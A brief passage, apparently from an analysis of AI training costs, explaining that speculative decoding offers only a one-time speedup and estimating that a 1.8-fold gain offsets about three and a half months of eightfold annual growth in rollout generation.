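A developer who generates rollouts on rented GPUs can offset some of the increase with faster decoding methods, but each method gives only a one-time speedup. If longer tasks raise the amount of generation eightfold a year, a 1.8-fold speedup from speculative decoding offsets about three and a half months of that growth.
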